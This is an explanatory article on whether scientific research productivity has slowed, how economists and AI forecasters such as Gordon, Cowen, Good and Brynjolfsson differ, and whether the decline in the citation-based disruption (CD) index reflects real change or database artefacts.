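# Is science slowing down, and is AI about to bring radical change?

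## How the slowdown question and the AI question are connected

For more than a decade, economists, historians of technology and investors have argued that research in rich countries delivers less than it used to. Far more people do research today than in 1950, yet productivity in the United States, which most of the evidence is about, has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the fifty years before. Separately, people have argued since the 1960s that machines able to do intellectual work will speed up research and, through it, the whole economy.

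These arguments can both be right, because one is about how much a given amount of research effort has produced in the past, and the other is a prediction about what will happen once machines supply much of that effort. But both need exact definitions before anyone can test them.

When economists say science is slowing down, they mean that research productivity has fallen. This is the growth rate of some result (the density of transistors on a chip, the yield of a crop, the output of an economy per unit of input) divided by the research effort behind it. Effort usually means research spending divided by the wage of a skilled researcher, which gives a number of "effective researchers". The slowdown claim is false if research productivity has stayed flat. The AI claim is that AI will, by some stated date, raise the growth of research results or of the economy well above its historical range.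 That claim is false if growth has stayed where it was by that date.

### Four things that "slowing" can mean

A slowdown in science could mean any of four things. Scientists might be making fewer discoveries a year. Each scientist might be making fewer discoveries, while the total keeps rising because there are more scientists. The discoveries might matter less. Or discoveries might be as numerous and important as ever but add less to economic growth. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. For instance, the yearly number of scientific papers has risen for decades, but that doesn't show whether the papers have become less important. Importance is the hardest of the four to measure, and much of the recent dispute about it is over the CD index, a score computed from citations.

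Total scientific output can grow while output per scientist falls, so a decline per scientist is easy to overlook. In *Scientific stagnation*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that world population rose from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 6 billion in 2000, a factor of 3.75. If the number of scientists had grown only as fast as the population, and each scientist in 2000 had achieved only half as much as one in 1900, science as a whole would still have produced almost twice as much. Someone comparing the totals for the two years would dismiss the idea of stagnation.

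Growth rates can hide a decline in the same way. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a country's technology by 2 percent a year, and fifty years later 4,000 researchers improve it at the same rate. Growth has not slowed, but research productivity has fallen by three-quarters, from 2 percent per thousand researchers to 0.5 percent. Growth held steady only because the country quadrupled its number of researchers. If it now stops adding researchers and research productivity keeps halving every 25 years, growth will fall to 1 percent a year after another 25 years.

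How far research productivity has fallen also depends on whether it is measured by absolute gains or by growth rates. Gwern quotes a calculation by the economist Benjamin Jones, who estimated that over the twentieth century the number of American knowledge-producing workers grew about 19-fold and productivity grew about 6-fold. Jones counted the absolute gain per worker, and by that measure the typical research worker in 2000 contributed about a third as much as one in 1900 (6 divided by 19). The definition above uses the growth rate instead. Since Jones assumed steady growth of 1.8 percent a year, the growth rate per worker fell to one-nineteenth, or about 5 percent, of its old level. Which measure is better depends on whether a 2 percent improvement to an advanced technology counts as the same achievement as a 2 percent improvement to a primitive one, or as a larger one. If it counts as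 larger, the headline figures overstate the fall in research productivity.

### Basic science, applied research and productivity

Basic science aims at understanding, while applied research aims at a product or process. Working out the shape of a protein is basic science, and finding a compound that blocks the protein is applied research. The economy gains only when doctors prescribe the compound and patients live longer or return to work. A slowdown can begin at any of these stages. Much of the best-known evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find, including the work of Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors on chips and crops, concerns applied research, so it cannot show by itself that physics or biology has slowed.

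The standard economic measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. Suppose an economy's output grows by 3 percent in a year, while hours of work grow by 1 percent and the stock of machines and buildings by 3 percent. If labour receives two-thirds of national income and capital one-third, economists credit labour with about 0.67 percentage points of the growth and capital with 1 point. The remaining 1.33 points are TFP growth.

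The economist Robert Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, applied this kind of accounting to 125 years of American data. Output per hour grew by 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Rising education and growing capital per worker together contributed about the same amount in each period. Almost all of the difference came from TFP, which grew nearly three times as fast in the middle period as in either of the others.

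Gordon calls TFP the best available proxy for innovation, but it is a remainder, so it also includes whatever else the accounts leave out, such as better management and errors in measuring prices. Gordon argues that these errors make the slowdown look smaller than it was, because official output figures missed more of the improvement in daily life before 1970 (running water, indoor bathrooms, the fall in infant deaths) than after. TFP is also a poor guide to when the research behind a gain was done. *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from Gordon's book, cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that almost four decades passed between the opening of Thomas Edison's first Manhattan power station, in 1882, and the surge in productivity from electric factories in the 1920s. Weak TFP growth today could therefore reflect poor research some decades ago, or good research that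 firms have yet to put to use.

### The stagnation thesis

The economist Tyler Cowen gave the thesis its popular name with *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown rich on three kinds of "low-hanging fruit" (free land, technological breakthroughs, and bright but uneducated children) and had used most of it up. His main evidence was that median family income would have passed $90,000 by the time he wrote if it had kept growing after 1973 at its earlier postwar rate. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that output per head had grown fairly well since 1973, so any explanation of the weak median must also explain why the average did better. Slower invention does not obviously explain this, since it ought to slow the growth of both.

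Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and a founder of PayPal, made a broader case the same year in *The End of the Future* (2011). He observed that travel had stopped getting faster when the Concorde retired in 2003, and that nuclear power had never become cheap. His best-known line, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", mocks the old length limit on Twitter posts. The writer Dan Wang, in *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, traces it to the manifesto of Thiel's investment firm. When Thiel used numbers, he tried to infer scientific progress from economic data. In a passage quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, he proposed that if economic gains had been limited, then perhaps scientific progress had been too. That inference is uncertain, because incomes can stall for reasons unrelated to science.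 He made a stronger argument, directly about research productivity, in a later conversation, The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, where he said that research inputs "have gone up a lot" and partly blamed the bureaucracy that grew up around science during the Second World War.

Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) gave the thesis its fullest history. Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and a few other "Great Inventions" of the late nineteenth century brought changes that could happen only once. No American household had electric wiring in 1880, but nearly every urban one had it by 1940. Inventions since 1970 have clustered in entertainment, communication and computing, on which American households and businesses spent only about 7 percent of GDP in 2014.

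Gordon expected innovation to continue at its recent pace, although readers often take him to have forecast the end of invention. He started from productivity growth of 1.38 percent a year, the average since 1970 excluding the exceptional internet decade of 1994–2004. He subtracted 0.18 percentage points for slowing gains in education, 0.4 for fewer hours of work per person as the baby-boom generation retires, 0.4 for rising inequality and 0.1 for the cost of public debt. That left growth of 0.3 percent a year in the disposable income of the median American from 2015 to 2040. None of these subtractions is for slower innovation, but the forecast depends heavily on his decision to treat 1994–2004 as a one-off.

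### The expectation of an intelligence explosion

The classic statement of the opposite expectation is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician Irving John Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

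The argument doesn't account for how much harder each successive improvement will be. Good came closest to addressing this in an aside, where he called it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no evidence for this. He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that did most to attach the word "singularity" to the idea.

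In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using what it already has to improve itself. The slowdown question is also about returns, in this case on research effort. In the imaginary country above, research effort had to double every 25 years to keep growth at 2 percent. If AI doubled the effort every five years, growth would speed up, at least at first. But faster progress would also use up the easier discoveries sooner, so the required effort would rise faster too. The outcome depends on whether the actual effort or the required effort rises faster.

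The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached similar conclusions by extrapolating from the history of computing and other technologies, in which he saw a general pattern of accelerating returns. Evidence of a slowdown weakens his argument much more than Good's. If most technologies improve slowly, and only an occasional one shoots up and then levels off, Kurzweil's general pattern is wrong, whereas Good's argument requires only that one technology cross one threshold. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) therefore made a case for an intelligence explosion that does not assume accelerating progress.

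### When AI would count as transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. That scale is hard to put a number on. Gordon cites an estimate that growth in the Western world averaged 0.06 percent a year from AD 1 to 1820, and American output per person grew by 2.11 percent a year from 1920 to 2014. That is a rise of about two percentage points, or about 35-fold. Another two-point rise would take American growth to a little over 4 percent a year, which fast-growing countries have often exceeded, while another 35-fold rise would take it above 70 percent, which no large economy has ever approached. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart, or one of them can say it will never arrive.

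It matters just as much whether a date refers to the arrival of a technology or to its effects. Electricity arrived with Edison's power station in 1882, but its effects came in the 1920s. Forecasts of AI that can match people at intellectual work are about the technology's arrival, while forecasts of economic growth are about its effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability), and he doubts that it is near.

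### Who holds which combination

Some people, including Kurzweil, deny that there has been much of a slowdown and also expect a great deal from AI. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply to Thiel, takes this view, arguing that small advances accumulate into large shifts and that AI is already reshaping economies. The online post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* takes a similar but more careful position. It accepts that ideas get harder to find and that growth has slowed for about fifty years, but treats those years as an aberration within a much longer acceleration. If difficulty were all that mattered, the post argues, hunter-gatherers would have made the fastest progress. This argument counts against the idea that decline is inevitable. It is less reassuring about the future, because the population grew during the long acceleration,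 and birth rates have since fallen across most of the world. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to make up for the missing researchers.

Fewer people openly defend the view that science is progressing steadily and AI will bring gradual change. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, but their reasoning does not depend on whether science is slowing.

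Most of the argument is between people who agree that something has slowed. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies information technology, expects AI to reverse the slump in productivity and has a bet with Gordon about it, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Under the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth outside farming and government averages more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029. The bet is easy to test, but 1.8 percent is a low bar for radical change. Productivity grew by 2.82 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, so Brynjolfsson could win comfortably even if growth this decade fell well short of that. Gwern describes a possible route to a far stronger reversal, in which human research flattens out while AI starts on a new curve of its own, with limits far beyond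 the human ones.

Cowen, who helped start the stagnation debate, expects much less. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. After fifty years, that would leave the economy about 28 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a big gain but not a second industrial revolution. He says he is optimistic about the technology itself but expects other parts of the economy to limit its effect. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, the pace of drug approval would become the limit. The sectors slowest to adopt AI would also make up a growing share of the economy. In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF likewise expects AI to help modestly with a persistent productivity problem.

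Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), give a different reason for expecting little from AI. They compare research to fishing, where AI may improve the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". This is the only objection in which the problem that slowed human research also limits AI. Cowen's obstacles mostly hinder the use of discoveries after they are made, so they would hold back growth even if there were plenty left to discover.

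How much AI can speed up science depends more on the cause of the slowdown than on its size. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) distinguishes between the possibility that discoveries have become harder to make and the possibility that people have become worse at making them, for example because scientists spend so much of their time competing for grants. If discoveries have become harder, AI can help, and how much depends on how fast it improves. If the trouble lies in institutions, better AI may not help much, because if every applicant uses it to draft grant applications, each has the same odds as before.

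## The disruption index and the decline it reports

The best-known evidence about science itself, as opposed to industry or the economy, comes from citations. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published it in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Nature, 2023). Forbes and The New York Times took it as a sign that breakthroughs were becoming rarer. The paper's claim rests on a score called the CD index, or disruption index.

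### How the CD index works

Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to study patents. They reasoned that when an invention replaces what came before, later inventors cite it and stop citing its predecessors. When it improves on what came before, they go on citing both. To score a paper (the "focal" paper), a researcher looks up its references and sorts later papers into three groups:

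- F papers cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- B papers cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The score is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If there are ten F papers, five B papers and five R papers, the score is (10 − 5) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.25, which makes the focal paper mildly disruptive. A score of 1 means that every later paper in the count cites the focal paper but not its references, and a score of -1 means that every one cites it alongside its references.

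Whether the score is positive or negative depends only on F and B. R papers pull it towards zero, so the focal paper's authors can affect the score through their choice of references. If the paper in the example had cited one more famous work that 500 other later papers also cite, R would rise from 5 to 505 and the score would fall to about 0.01, even if everyone who built on the paper cited the same works as before. Most real scores are this small. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,214 recent papers, and the middle half lay between -0.005 and 0.

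Park and his co-authors counted citations for five years after publication and call this version of the index CD5. They illustrate it with two famous papers that each received more than a hundred citations in that time. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it superseded earlier proposals, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, which later biologists had little reason to cite. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which used existing theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, scores -0.22, because physicists kept citing the theorems alongside it. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean that a paper was unimportant.

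### What Park, Leahey and Funk found

"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" scored about 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents granted from 1976 to 2010, then repeated the main analysis on four other collections containing 20 million papers. Average disruptiveness fell in every broad field. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest falls.

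| Type of work | Field | Average CD5 at start | Average CD5 in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, from 1945 | Social sciences | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, from 1945 | Physical sciences | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, from 1980 | Computers and communications | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, from 1980 | Drugs and medical | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The decline was steepest in the early years. For patents it began to level off between 2000 and 2005, and in the life and physical sciences it had been fairly modest since about 1980. This timing makes it harder to use the index to explain the economic slowdown, because disruptiveness fell fastest in the early postwar decades, when, by Gordon's figures, American productivity grew fastest. A long delay between research and its economic effects could explain the mismatch, but we can't tell from the citation data whether there was one.

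Park and his co-authors thought the similar declines across fields counted against the "low-hanging fruit" explanation, since there is no reason for sociology and chemistry to run out of easy discoveries at the same time. But a change in how all scientists cite would also produce this pattern.

They therefore looked for evidence outside citations. Disruptive work ought to need new words, so they measured the share of unique words in titles. Between 1945 and 2010 this share fell by 76.5 percent for papers in the social sciences and by 88 percent in technology. New combinations of words also became rarer. Verbs such as "produce", "form", "prepare" and "make" were common in early titles but gave way to "improve", "enhance" and "use". The change in verbs is suggestive, but someone has to decide which verbs count as disruptive. The share of unique words tends to fall as a literature grows, because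 a large body of text repeats more of its words than a small one does, unless the researcher compares equal amounts of text.

The decline also appeared when Park and his co-authors looked only at papers in Nature, Science and Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and when they looked only at Nobel-winning discoveries. They ran these checks because a flood of mediocre papers might have dragged the average down. They attributed the decline partly to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, and pointed to rising self-citation and the growing share of citations that goes to the most-cited 1 percent of papers.

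### A stable number and a falling share

They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year barely changed over the whole period, which the newspaper coverage mostly missed. The share of disruptive works fell because the number of other works grew enormously.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in one year, 50 of them highly disruptive, and forty years later publishes 10,000 in a year, again with 50 highly disruptive ones. The share of highly disruptive papers has fallen from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the average score has probably fallen too. So if the index is right, science is making fewer breakthroughs per paper, but no fewer each year.

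How worrying that is depends on why the other 9,000 papers exist. If each takes as much work as a paper did forty years earlier, the field now puts in ten times the effort for the same number of disruptive results, which would be the kind of fall in research productivity that economists describe. If scientists have instead learned to split one result into several papers, effort has grown by much less. Citation data can't show which explanation is right, because they record papers and not the hours or money behind them.

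Park and his co-authors offered two explanations for the stable number of disruptive works. Science may have a fixed "carrying capacity" for such work, in which case more funding will not produce more of it. Alternatively, the number may depend on what funders want and which subjects are ready for new discoveries, since the fields producing disruptive work kept changing. Both explanations assume that the scores are accurate. If gaps in the databases made older papers look more disruptive than they were, as critics argue, the true number of disruptive works may have risen.

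### The inventory of 105 studies

Many researchers have since looked for the same decline. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive*, collected 105 relevant studies and reported that the large majority found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the paper's five authors, so they are partly defending their own result.

They started with four well-known papers on disruptiveness, including the 2023 paper, then retrieved 1,587 works that cite at least one of them and added others by hand. They kept studies that contained original evidence on trends and either used an established disruption measure or explicitly examined disruption over time. Studies mainly about something else, such as team size, could qualify if they also reported a trend. Including these studies reduces the risk that the sample contains only work that was published because it found a striking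 trend.

A count of 105 still exaggerates the amount of independent evidence. Most of the studies compute some version of the CD index from a handful of overlapping databases, so any fault in the index or the databases would affect all of them. The count also includes critics. Holst and co-authors argued in 2024 that faulty data drive the decline, but Wu and colleagues list their paper because its own statistical models still show disruptiveness falling. They also list a paper in which Petersen and co-authors reproduce the decline but blame citation inflation. Both groups of critics report falling scores but deny that much about science can be inferred from them.

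Studies that avoid citations are more useful here, because mistakes in citation data cannot affect them. In the inventory they include work on the text of patents and on these subjects:

- 4,114 car models sold from 2014 to 2023, and 12,554 mobile products released from 1994 to 2023, with similarity between products standing in for citations
- 27,352 recordings of forró, a Brazilian style of music, compared by their sound
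- 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints, compared by image-recognition software
- American companies, where the chance that a rival displaces a leading firm is less than half what it was in the late 1990s

All of them show a decline, but they don't all bear on science. The company figures measure competition between firms, which can weaken for reasons unrelated to invention. The studies of phones, music and prints each follow one kind of product or art, either from its early days or through its later ones. The first phones in a product line have few predecessors to resemble, so later models will almost inevitably look less disruptive. A study in the same inventory found this pattern across 175 scientific fields, where research was most disruptive when a field was being created and less so as it matured. Even if every field becomes less disruptive with age, innovation as a whole could hold steady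 as long as new fields keep appearing.

The exceptions fit this picture. In fetal surgery, a young specialty, disruptiveness rose between 1975 and 2021. In AI research it fell from 1950 to 2014, then climbed as deep learning (the training of large neural networks) came to dominate the field. Economics papers that use machine learning became more disruptive than other economics papers, and the gap widened after 2010. The AI result is less certain than the others because a separate study of AI patents found a decline in nearly every branch over the past two decades.

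Wu and colleagues argue that the exceptions are also evidence against the critics, since a fault in the measurement would show up in every field alike. But a fault in the data could easily be worse in some fields than in others, because fields differ in how long their reference lists are and how well the databases cover them.

### Iraq, Nigeria and the meaning of a high score

All of this assumes that a high CD index indicates innovation. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) deny this in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a reply to a paper in Science by Cui and co-authors, which used the index to argue that ageing scientists do less disruptive work. In one chart, Cui and co-authors showed each country's share of papers with a score above zero. They labelled India and China as examples of countries with young scientists and disruptive research, but did not label the countries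 with the highest shares.

When Larrègue and Gingras added the labels, Iraq ranked first, with 57.5 percent of its papers counted as disruptive, followed by Nigeria with 56 percent. India was 26th with 34.3 percent and China 66th with 26.9 percent. Youth can't explain why Iraq and Nigeria rank so far above China, because the average scientist in each of the three countries had been publishing for almost exactly the same time, a little over five years.

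Nobody involved in the dispute takes the high shares of disruptive papers in Iraq and Nigeria as evidence that these countries lead the world in scientific breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the score reflects citation habits that have little to do with a paper's content, or that scientists in these countries replace internationally known references with local ones. The ten countries with the highest shares published an average of 1,836 papers each, against 27,196 for the ten with the lowest. Across all countries, though, the correlation between the size of a research system and its share was weak (about -0.2), so size is at most part of the explanation.

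A paper can get a high score with very few citations. Suppose two later papers cite the focal paper but none of its references, one cites both the focal paper and a reference, and none cite only the references. The score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, which is more than half of Watson and Crick's.

The share of papers scoring above zero is a crude statistic, because an obscure paper can score above zero as easily as a landmark one. The averages that Park and his co-authors report have a similar weakness, since a paper with three citations counts as much as one with three thousand. The country figures may also help explain the decline. If papers from small research systems score high today because databases miss many of the works they cite, papers from the 1940s and 1950s may score high for the same reason.

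### Why the social sciences score highest

The social sciences had the highest average disruption score of the four broad fields throughout the period Park and his co-authors studied, though few people would expect sociology and political science to overturn their foundations more often than physics does. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues, 2026) proposes four ways a paper can score high without disrupting anything.

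An author may give an old idea a new name, after which others cite the new name and forget the original. Newig and colleagues call this pseudo-novelty. They searched a large database for papers whose titles, summaries or keywords offer a "fresh look" and found over 4,900, which they take as a sign of the appetite for pseudo-novelty. The social sciences supplied 27 percent of these but only 8 percent of all the papers in the database. Scholars may also cite a famous work to show allegiance, without using it or anything it was based on. An author may carelessly leave out relevant earlier work, so that later readers never learn of it. Finally, a review may summarise its field so well that people cite the review and not the studies in it. The index counts this as disruption, even though knowledge is accumulating as it should.

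These mechanisms are probably more common in fields without a shared body of theory, where each researcher frames the problem afresh. The databases add to the effect, because social scientists often cite books that the databases do not cover. When a later author cites both a paper and one of these books that the paper cites, the software misses the book and counts the citation as F when it should be B.

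Newig and colleagues present all this as hypotheses and have not measured how many papers each one affects. Earlier work by Wu, Wang and Evans found that review articles were more consolidating than original research, which counts against the point about reviews. Newig and colleagues object that this work covered only journals with "annual" or "review" in their titles. If the argument is meant to explain the decline as well as the ranking of fields, these habits would have to have become rarer over time. But Newig and colleagues cite evidence that careless and selective citation has grown, which should have raised scores.

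### Tests against experts and Nobel Prizes

Defenders of the index rely on a 2019 survey that allows its scores to be compared with scientists' own judgement. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) re-examined the survey in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*. Interviewers asked scientists at ten leading research institutions to name disruptive papers and consolidating papers, which develop existing ideas, and twenty scholars gave 190 responses. The index agreed with every choice of a most disruptive paper and all but six choices of a most consolidating one. The papers named as disruptive had an average score of 0.21, which put them in the top 1 percent.

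This supports the index, but only for a limited use. The scholars chose memorable papers from the two extremes, and a measure can sort extremes correctly but still be unreliable for the millions of papers in between. The papers that experts picked as disruptive also scored only 0.21, while the average social science paper of 1945 scored 0.52. The two calculations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to believe that ordinary papers in 1945 were more disruptive than the landmarks.

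Nobel-winning papers tend to score high on the disruption index, but largely because of how many citations and references they have. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, scored 302 Nobel-winning papers and 278 papers that the editors of the American Physical Society's journals had chosen as milestones, and found that most scored high. The researchers then shuffled the citations at random, so that each paper kept its number of references and citations but lost any real connection to the works that cited it. If the high scores came from displacing earlier work, shuffling should have eliminated them, but even more of the Nobel papers landed in the top 10 percent. Once the researchers took citation counts into account, the index did not help to predict which papers were prize-winners or milestones.

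Kim and colleagues found that some of the landmark papers scored very low because they cited a companion paper on the same discovery. Suppose two papers announce the same discovery, and twenty later papers cite both of them and nothing earlier. Each has an F of 20 and a score of 1, the highest possible. If one of the two had cited the other, all twenty later papers would also be citing one of its references. They would move from F to B, and its score would drop to -1, the lowest possible. The ten papers on which the index disagreed most with Kim and colleagues' own measure all involved discoveries made simultaneously or published in two parts. Kohn and Sham's paper may be a similar case, since it used theorems from a paper that Kohn had published with Pierre Hohenberg only a year earlier.

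Tests against other expert judgements have given mixed results. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments to physics papers by experts* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) compared several versions of the index with a list of milestones from the journal Physical Review Letters. A variant that counts a B paper only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references did better than the original version, probably because one shared reference is weak evidence that two papers depend on the same earlier work. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure* (Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) used a service in which biologists and medical researchers label papers as, for example, reporting a new finding. According to Newig and colleagues, papers with such labels tended to have lower scores on the original index.

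Leibel and colleagues tested two versions of the disruption index against a survey in which scientists in Norway had rated some of their own papers. The scientists considered 327 of the 1,214 papers groundbreaking. These scored slightly lower on the original index than the same scientists' other papers, and the five-reference variant showed no clear difference. Both versions did worse when the test was restricted to papers with the most complete citation records, so incomplete data do not explain the poor results. Scientists may overrate their own work, although comparing papers by the same author removes some of that bias.

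Groundbreaking work also doesn't have to displace earlier work. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis of 335 papers behind Science magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" awards, which found that 77 percent answered a known question in a way that agreed with existing theory and only 11 percent challenged the earlier literature. A displacement index would miss most of these breakthroughs even if it measured displacement perfectly.

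Lin, Li and Wu now make a narrower claim, that the index measures how far a paper replaces its most cited reference as the answer to the same question. This is easier to defend than the claim that it measures innovation, but it makes the decline harder to interpret. Researchers might replace their predecessors less often because they have stopped having bold ideas, or because more of what their predecessors found was correct and still worth citing. The narrower claim also doesn't solve what Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics*, consider one of the index's main weaknesses. Scores depend on when a paper appeared, so the same score may not mean the same thing for a paper from 1950 as for one from 2010.

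## Whether the measured decline in disruptiveness is a data artefact

The disruption index can use only the references recorded in a database. Five researchers, most of them at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), argue that databases record references less completely for older papers, and that these gaps produced most of the decline that Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023. Nature published their critique and a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk on 12 August 2026. The critics had submitted it in 2023, according to a VUB statement (2026). By the time the critique appeared, scientists had cited the original paper more than 1,000 times.

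### Why a missing reference list gives a perfect score

B and R count only later papers that cite at least one of the focal paper's references. If the database lists no references for the focal paper, both are therefore zero, and the score (F − B) / (F + B + R) becomes F / F, or 1. A single citation is enough to earn it. (With no citations at all, the score is 0 / 0 and has no value.)

A fairly small share of papers with missing references can raise the average a lot, because each of them scores 1 and most other papers score close to zero. Suppose a database lacks the references of 30 in every 100 papers from 1945 and 4 in every 100 from 2010, and all the other papers score zero. The average falls from 0.30 to 0.04, even though scientists have gone on writing the same kind of paper.

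*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) compared 22,406 review articles with the 1.58 million papers they reviewed. The reviews had a lower average disruptiveness score, at -0.001 against 0.018. Excluding works with no recorded references, which made up less than 2.5 percent of the total, reversed the order, with the reviews at -0.006 and the reviewed papers at -0.007.

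### What the critics found

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a software fault had removed every work with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from the 2023 paper's graphs of how scores were distributed. Park, Leahey and Funk drew the graphs with seaborn, and the version they used dropped the highest values from some histograms without warning. The graphs left out 972,161 papers (4.3 percent of all papers) and 142,362 patents (4.9 percent of all patents), but these works still counted towards the yearly averages.

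When Holst and colleagues removed every work with a score of 1, the decline almost completely disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. The decline for papers also almost completely disappeared in four other collections that the 2023 paper had used as checks.

Park, Leahey and Funk based their main 2023 results for papers on Web of Science, a commercial database, and the data they could make public did not show which papers lacked references. To find out where the perfect scores came from, the critics therefore analysed about 40 million papers in SciSciNet, a free database. Of the papers with a perfect score of 1, 97 percent had no recorded references. Among patents with a score of 1, the figure was 78 percent.

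Finally, the critics checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. They concluded that the falling curves in the 2023 paper "trace how metadata quality has increased over time".

The hand check is weaker evidence than it seems because its 100 papers came from SciSciNet, so the 93 percent figure may not hold for the 970,000 papers in Web of Science. But removing the perfect scores flattened the curve in Web of Science too. A work with no recorded references scores 1 whether the database is missing its references or it never had any, so the raw curve depends heavily on these works in either database.

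Some works without references may deserve a perfect score. Park, Leahey and Funk say they included these works deliberately, because pioneers sometimes have nobody to cite. Their examples include Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography and a 1985 paper on the geometry of cutting paper, whose authors wrote that "no references on this topic seem to exist". Such papers could explain the decline only if they were common in 1945 and had become rare by 2010, and neither side has counted them.

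The critics softened their claim between preprint and publication. The title of the 2024 preprint called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline. The title in Nature is "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", which allows for a real decline as well. In public, the critics have stayed closer to the earlier wording. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, says in the VUB statement that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected.

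### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) tested the finding with their critics' regression model in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the preprint of their reply. The model estimates how the score changes from year to year while holding constant other factors, such as the number of references. The critics had added a yes-or-no marker for works with no recorded references, so that these works could no longer drive the trend. With the marker included, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

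According to the reply, the fall for papers equals the difference between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. That difference is 0.091, which is close to the fall but not equal to it. The comparison is less impressive because Kim and colleagues found that Nobel-winning papers score just as high after the citations are randomly shuffled, so a high score is not a good sign of their originality.

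Park and colleagues also took SciSciNet's ready-made scores, which leave out works without references, and ranked all papers from least to most disruptive. The average rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. By the same method, the share of women on research teams rose by 13.6 points and team size by 28 points. Ranks can make a small change look big here because so many papers have nearly identical scores. Park and colleagues calculate in their reply that adding 0.082 to a mid-ranked paper's score would lift it to the 93rd percentile.

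All these falls are statistically significant, as INSEAD, the business school where Park works, stresses in its announcement of the reply. But with more than 20 million papers, even a trivial change would be statistically significant, so significance is little evidence that the decline is large enough to matter.

In the rest of the reply, Park and colleagues challenge the critics' data. The share of works without references is nearly three times as large in SciSciNet as in Web of Science. They matched 53 percent of the critics' sample to Web of Science and classed about 20 percent of the matched works as something other than research. These included 2.8 million editorials, letters, corrections and similar items, and 1.5 million books and conference proceedings. A title search found 456 *For Dummies* guides and five books from the *Captain Underpants* series. In a separate match with another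 database, such material made up 40 percent of the works from 1945 but only 8 percent of those from 2010, so the share of works without references would have fallen even without errors in the data.

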